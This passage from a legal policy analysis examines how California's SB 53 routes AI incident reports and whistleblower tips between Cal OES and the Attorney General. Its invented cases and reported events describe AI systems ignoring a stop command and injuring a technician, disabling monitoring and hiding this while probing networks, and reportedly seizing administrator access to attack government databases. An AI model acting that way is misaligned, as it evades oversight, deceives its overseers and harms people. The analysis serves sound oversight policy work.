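The other main criticism is that the threshold for danger is too high. A risk to 49 people does not count unless it also threatens over $1 billion in property damage. A risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents does not count either. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a safety problem would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe the danger is that great, not proof. Even so, few people could confidently estimate whether a new kind of failure would injure 20 people or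 60, and an employee who guesses wrong could lose protection.

Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also criticized the same test, calling it subjective and arguing that existing whistleblower law was sufficient. But existing law covered mainly illegal conduct, and the working group had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

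SB 53 changed that for large frontier developers by making it a violation not to follow their published frameworks. Any of their employees can now report such a violation, whatever their role and however small the danger. This partly answers both criticisms, but only where the company has made a clear promise.

### The Attorney General's annual report

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report annually on the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. This annual report closely resembles the one Cal OES must produce on incidents.

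| | Attorney General's report | Cal OES's report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed | Critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed |
| Form | Anonymized and aggregated | Anonymized and aggregated |
| Must not compromise | Trade secrets, developers' cybersecurity, public safety, national security or *a covered employee's confidentiality* | Trade secrets, developers' cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
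| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Legislature and Governor |
| Duty to review the underlying reports | None in the Act | Must review developers' reports; may review the public's |

Both agencies must also leave out anything that federal or state law prohibits them from disclosing. As of early December 2026, neither had issued its first report, which was not yet due.

The Attorney General's report need not include violations reported under section 1102.5 by employees who are not covered employees. If 20 engineers outside the safety team reported that their company was ignoring its framework, and no covered employee reported anything, the report's total could be zero. The report would also not include reports that covered employees make only inside their company or to a federal authority.

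As with Cal OES's report, anonymity will be hard to preserve if there are few cases to describe. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though there are probably more now. Even a brief description could point to the small team that knew about the problem.

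## How incident information can pass between the two agencies

Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to report an incident, but developers send their reports to Cal OES. To prove that a report was late or missing, the Attorney General's lawyers need to know what Cal OES received. The Act lets the two agencies share most of this information but does not require them to.

| Information | Agency that holds it first | Does the transmission clause cover it? | Main limit on sharing |
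|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Cal OES | Yes | The sender must weigh four kinds of risk |
| Internal-use summaries | Cal OES | No | Only staff with a specific need to know may see them |
| Covered employees' reports | Attorney General | Yes | The same four risks, and confidentiality during the hotline's initial review |
| Subpoenaed documents | Attorney General | No | General law restricts the sharing of confidential business information |

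### The transmission clause

Under section 22757.13(e) as enacted, the Attorney General or Cal OES "may transmit" reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies".

The word "may" makes every transfer optional. The clause sets no deadline for sharing and lists no event that requires it. Cal OES could receive an incident report in which a developer admits a violation and, without breaking the Act, never tell the Attorney General.

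An agency that sends a report must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. It does not have to record its reasoning, notify the developer or remove names, and it may send the report despite the risks. The list does not include the confidentiality of employees, which the Attorney General must protect in the annual report. An agency could therefore send an employee's report in full without breaching this clause, even if that revealed who wrote it.

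The list of recipients does not include city police, district attorneys or the governments of other states. The clause does not ban sharing with them, so other laws may still allow an agency to give them reports.

### Whether the Attorney General can receive incident reports

The clause names the Attorney General as a sender but not as a recipient. So Cal OES can use it to send the Attorney General an incident report only if the Attorney General's office, or the Department of Justice, is an "appropriate state agency".

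The Attorney General's office very probably counts as an appropriate state agency under the clause on sharing incident reports. The Government Code's general definition of a state agency, in section 11000, includes every state office, officer and department. That definition does not govern the Business and Professions Code, which contains the clause, but it reflects ordinary usage in California law. The office is also an obvious place to send evidence of a late report, because only the Attorney General can sue over one. And the clause lets the Attorney General pass on incident reports, which implies that the office will sometimes have them.

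A developer could reply that the Legislature named the Attorney General as a sender in the same sentence, and would have named that office as a recipient too if it had wanted it to receive reports. The mention of the Attorney General as a sender could also be left over from the July 2025 version of the bill, under which incident reports went to that office. But the same reasoning would stop the Attorney General from using the clause to send employees' reports to Cal OES, because the clause also names Cal OES only as a sender. Each agency could then inform the rest of state government but not the other agency, and it is hard to see why the Legislature would have wanted that.

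The dispute may not matter much in practice. The Act does not forbid Cal OES from sharing an incident report with the Attorney General, who could also subpoena the developer's copy.

### Internal-use summaries

Internal-use summaries are harder to share because the transmission clause does not cover them. Cal OES must also limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information".

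The rule still leaves room for sharing. Access is not limited to Cal OES's own personnel, and a state lawyer investigating whether a particular summary is misleading would seem to have a specific need to read it. Cal OES could also confirm whether and when a summary arrived without showing it to anyone, which would be enough to establish that a developer had sent nothing. The Attorney General can separately demand the full assessment from the developer, whereas Cal OES receives only the summary.

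The need-to-know limit may also cover some incident reports, but this is less clear. The limit applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Read literally, the limit covers every incident report that states such an association.

The narrower reading is better. The limit comes right after the rule on submitting summaries, and the Act's public-records exemption calls those summaries "a report of assessments". The transmission clause also covers incident reports and does not exclude those involving internal use. The choice of reading matters in practice because an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion begins in a company's own tests. On the broad reading, Cal OES could still show such a report to a lawyer working on the case, but it could not routinely copy every report to the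 Attorney General's office.

### The public-records exemption

The California Public Records Act gives people a right to request documents from state and local agencies. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from the act. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, and the Legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

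An exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but does not by itself forbid the agency from releasing the document. This one also has gaps:

- It covers the reports, but not clearly Cal OES's own notes and emails about them.
- It does not cover a 24-hour warning that goes only to the police, although the general exemption for law enforcement investigations might.
- It may not cover a report about a near miss that falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer thinking of reporting one voluntarily cannot be sure that the report would stay private.

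Sharing an exempt report with the Attorney General should not make it public. Under section 7921.505 of the Government Code, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally can no longer withhold it from others. This does not apply to disclosure to a government agency that agrees to keep the material confidential. Only people the head of the receiving agency has authorized in writing may then see it. Cal OES would be wise to obtain that agreement before sending a report.

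The Legislature has its own open-records law, and federal agencies are subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act, so SB 53's exemption does not determine whether they must release reports sent to them. A report could also become public if the Attorney General filed it in court, since California court records are open unless a law or a judge's order keeps them confidential.

### What the Attorney General can subpoena and share

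The Attorney General can obtain far more than Cal OES receives. Sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code let the heads of state departments issue subpoenas during an investigation, before suing anyone. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), California's Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's use of this power. The department must have authority to make the inquiry, and the demand must be reasonably specific and relevant. The Attorney General could therefore subpoena a company's system logs, staff emails and complete risk assessments, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena if the company refused.

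Passing this material to Cal OES is harder. Section 11183 makes it a crime for an officer to reveal confidential business information obtained by subpoena, with limited exceptions. One exception lets the officer share it with an agency "responsible for enforcing" laws related to the suspected violation, if that agency agrees to protect the information. Cal OES administers SB 53's reporting system but cannot enforce the Act, so it may not qualify. The transmission clause would not cover logs or emails, because they are neither incident reports nor employees' reports.

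The Attorney General may therefore be freer to give Cal OES an employee's tip than the evidence that confirms it. This could matter in an emergency. The Attorney General's November complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company and attacked foreign government databases that stored sensitive health information. Cal OES's cybersecurity staff would want to know about such events while they were happening, whether or not the law required a report. Cal OES can read the facts once the Attorney General puts them in a public complaint, but that can be months after the events.

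### Two invented cases

A large frontier developer might, for example, be using a model to run laboratory equipment. On 10 May 2027 the model does not stop when commanded and injures a technician. Staff establish on 14 May that they had lost control of the model, so the company must report to Cal OES by 29 May. It files on 21 June, 23 days late.

Cal OES must review the report, but may not be able to tell that it is late. The deadline runs from the date of discovery, but the only date the Act requires in the report is that of the incident. A report sent 42 days after the incident could be on time, even though the gap looks suspicious. If the company had first blamed a wiring fault and discovered the loss of control on 8 June, its report would have arrived two days before the deadline. Cal OES can ask when the company discovered the incident, but the company can decline to answer. Cal OES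 could reduce this problem by asking for the discovery date on its form, because the Act's list of required items is only a minimum.

If Cal OES suspects a violation, it may send the report to the Attorney General, who can subpoena the emails of 14 May and sue for up to $1 million. If the usual one-year limit applies, the Attorney General has until about the end of May 2028 to sue. If Cal OES doesn't send it, the incident might next appear in the agency's annual report in early 2028, without the company's name.

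**A tip about an incident not reported to Cal OES.** In July 2027 a model doing ordinary coding work disables its developer's monitoring and hides this from staff while it probes outside networks. The developer discovers the incident on 20 July, decides that the deception did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and files no report with Cal OES. A covered employee disagrees and calls the Attorney General's hotline on 6 September.

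If the employee is right, the report was due on 4 August. The Attorney General's lawyers first need to know whether Cal OES has received it. They must keep the employer's name confidential during the initial review of a hotline call, so they may hesitate to ask Cal OES about the company directly. They could instead ask for a list of all incident reports since July, or formally refer the call to Cal OES as an appropriate authority.

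Cal OES replies that it has no report of the incident. The Attorney General then subpoenas the company's logs and must prove that the incident meets the Act's definition. Cal OES's technical staff might be well placed to judge whether it does, but the limits on sharing subpoenaed documents could prevent them from seeing the logs. The employee's call would count toward the Attorney General's annual report. The incident would appear in Cal OES's annual report only if Cal OES had reviewed it, and the Act does not require that review when the information comes from an employee.

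### If Cal OES accepts a federal standard

A developer that follows a federal standard that Cal OES has designated no longer has to report incidents to Cal OES, according to the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

This would leave both California agencies with less information. Cal OES would have no incident report from that developer to review or pass on, and its annual report could omit the developer's incidents. The Attorney General could still act on a breach of the federal standard, but the best evidence might be in a federal agency's files. The Act cannot require a federal agency to share those files, so the Attorney General might have to seek the same records from the developer.

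The option replaces only the duties in section 22757.13, which include the 24-hour warning. Section 22757.12 requires the internal-use summaries, so large frontier developers would still have to send those to Cal OES.

In May 2026 the Cal OES web page for the portal directed developers to the state's own system and mentioned no federal alternative. A voluntary federal document could in principle qualify as an alternative, since the Act allows Cal OES to designate guidance. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. Cal OES could designate such a framework only if it stated incident-reporting standards as strict as California's and was intended to address catastrophic risk. Designation seems politically unlikely, because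 Cal OES is part of the office of Governor Newsom, who has accused the federal government of failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

### Whether Cal OES should have to refer violations

One argument for separating the reports from enforcement is that a company may describe its mistakes more fully to an agency that cannot sue it. American aviation uses this approach. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, who might be reluctant to send them to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally does not use the reports to punish people.

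SB 53 provides much weaker protection. Cal OES can give the Attorney General a report with the company's name on it, and nothing in the Act prevents the Attorney General from using it as evidence. A careful lawyer would advise a developer to write every report as if the Attorney General will read it. Separating the two agencies therefore does little to make developers more candid, though they may still speak more freely with Cal OES staff in informal conversations.

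Emergency response is a better reason to send reports to Cal OES. State law requires its Cybersecurity Integration Center to maintain a Cyber Incident Response Team, which is California's primary unit for leading cyber threat detection and response (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). The Governor of California (2026) described the center in August as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. Lawyers preparing a penalty case could not do this emergency work. This is a reason for Cal OES to receive reports first, but it would still apply if Cal OES had to send the Attorney General a copy.

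The argument for requiring referral starts with the lack of other evidence of violations, which ARI also criticized. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the two agencies collaborate closely to understand emerging threats and assess possible violations, and argues that each needs access to specialist expertise. Optional sharing may be enough while the staff of both agencies get along and have time, but it is fragile, and the law's enforcement depends on it.

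A narrow duty to notify the Attorney General would probably work best. Cal OES could be required to do so, within a fixed time, when a report was late or suggested that a developer had violated its framework or misled the public. Other reports could stay with Cal OES, which would preserve whatever candor developers now show in them. The drawback is that Cal OES's small SB 53 staff would have to spot legal violations. Sending the Attorney General a simple log of who reported and when would reduce that burden.

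The agencies could arrange much of this through a written agreement, which the Act neither requires nor prevents. The agreement could name a contact in each office, set a deadline for referrals and include the confidentiality promise that protects shared records from disclosure.

These rules help only if developers have incidents they must report. In a commentary, the same institute (LawAI) doubted that even the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable.

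### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when danger is imminent. New York also divides the work between a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and its attorney general, who can bring lawsuits. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections, so New York's attorney general may depend more on what developers report.

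Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could reveal an incident that a company never reported. Under SB 53, neither Cal OES nor California's Attorney General can count on learning about such an incident.

### The proposals of November 2026

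Two documents published in November 2026 call for giving the government more information. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and consequential as models improve.

The state's own recommendations go further. They include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and a group of outside experts while developing them. The summary does not specify which further incidents developers would have to report. A lower threshold could cover events like the Hugging Face intrusion. Senator Wiener considers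 the omission of that intrusion from SB 53 a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The summary gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an agency, and the choice of agency would affect how the two need to share information. If Cal OES held the power, developers would be reporting to an agency that could shut down their models, which would further weaken the argument from candor. If the Attorney General had to seek a court order, that office would need incident reports within hours, and the present clause sets no deadline. The Legislature may face this choice soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
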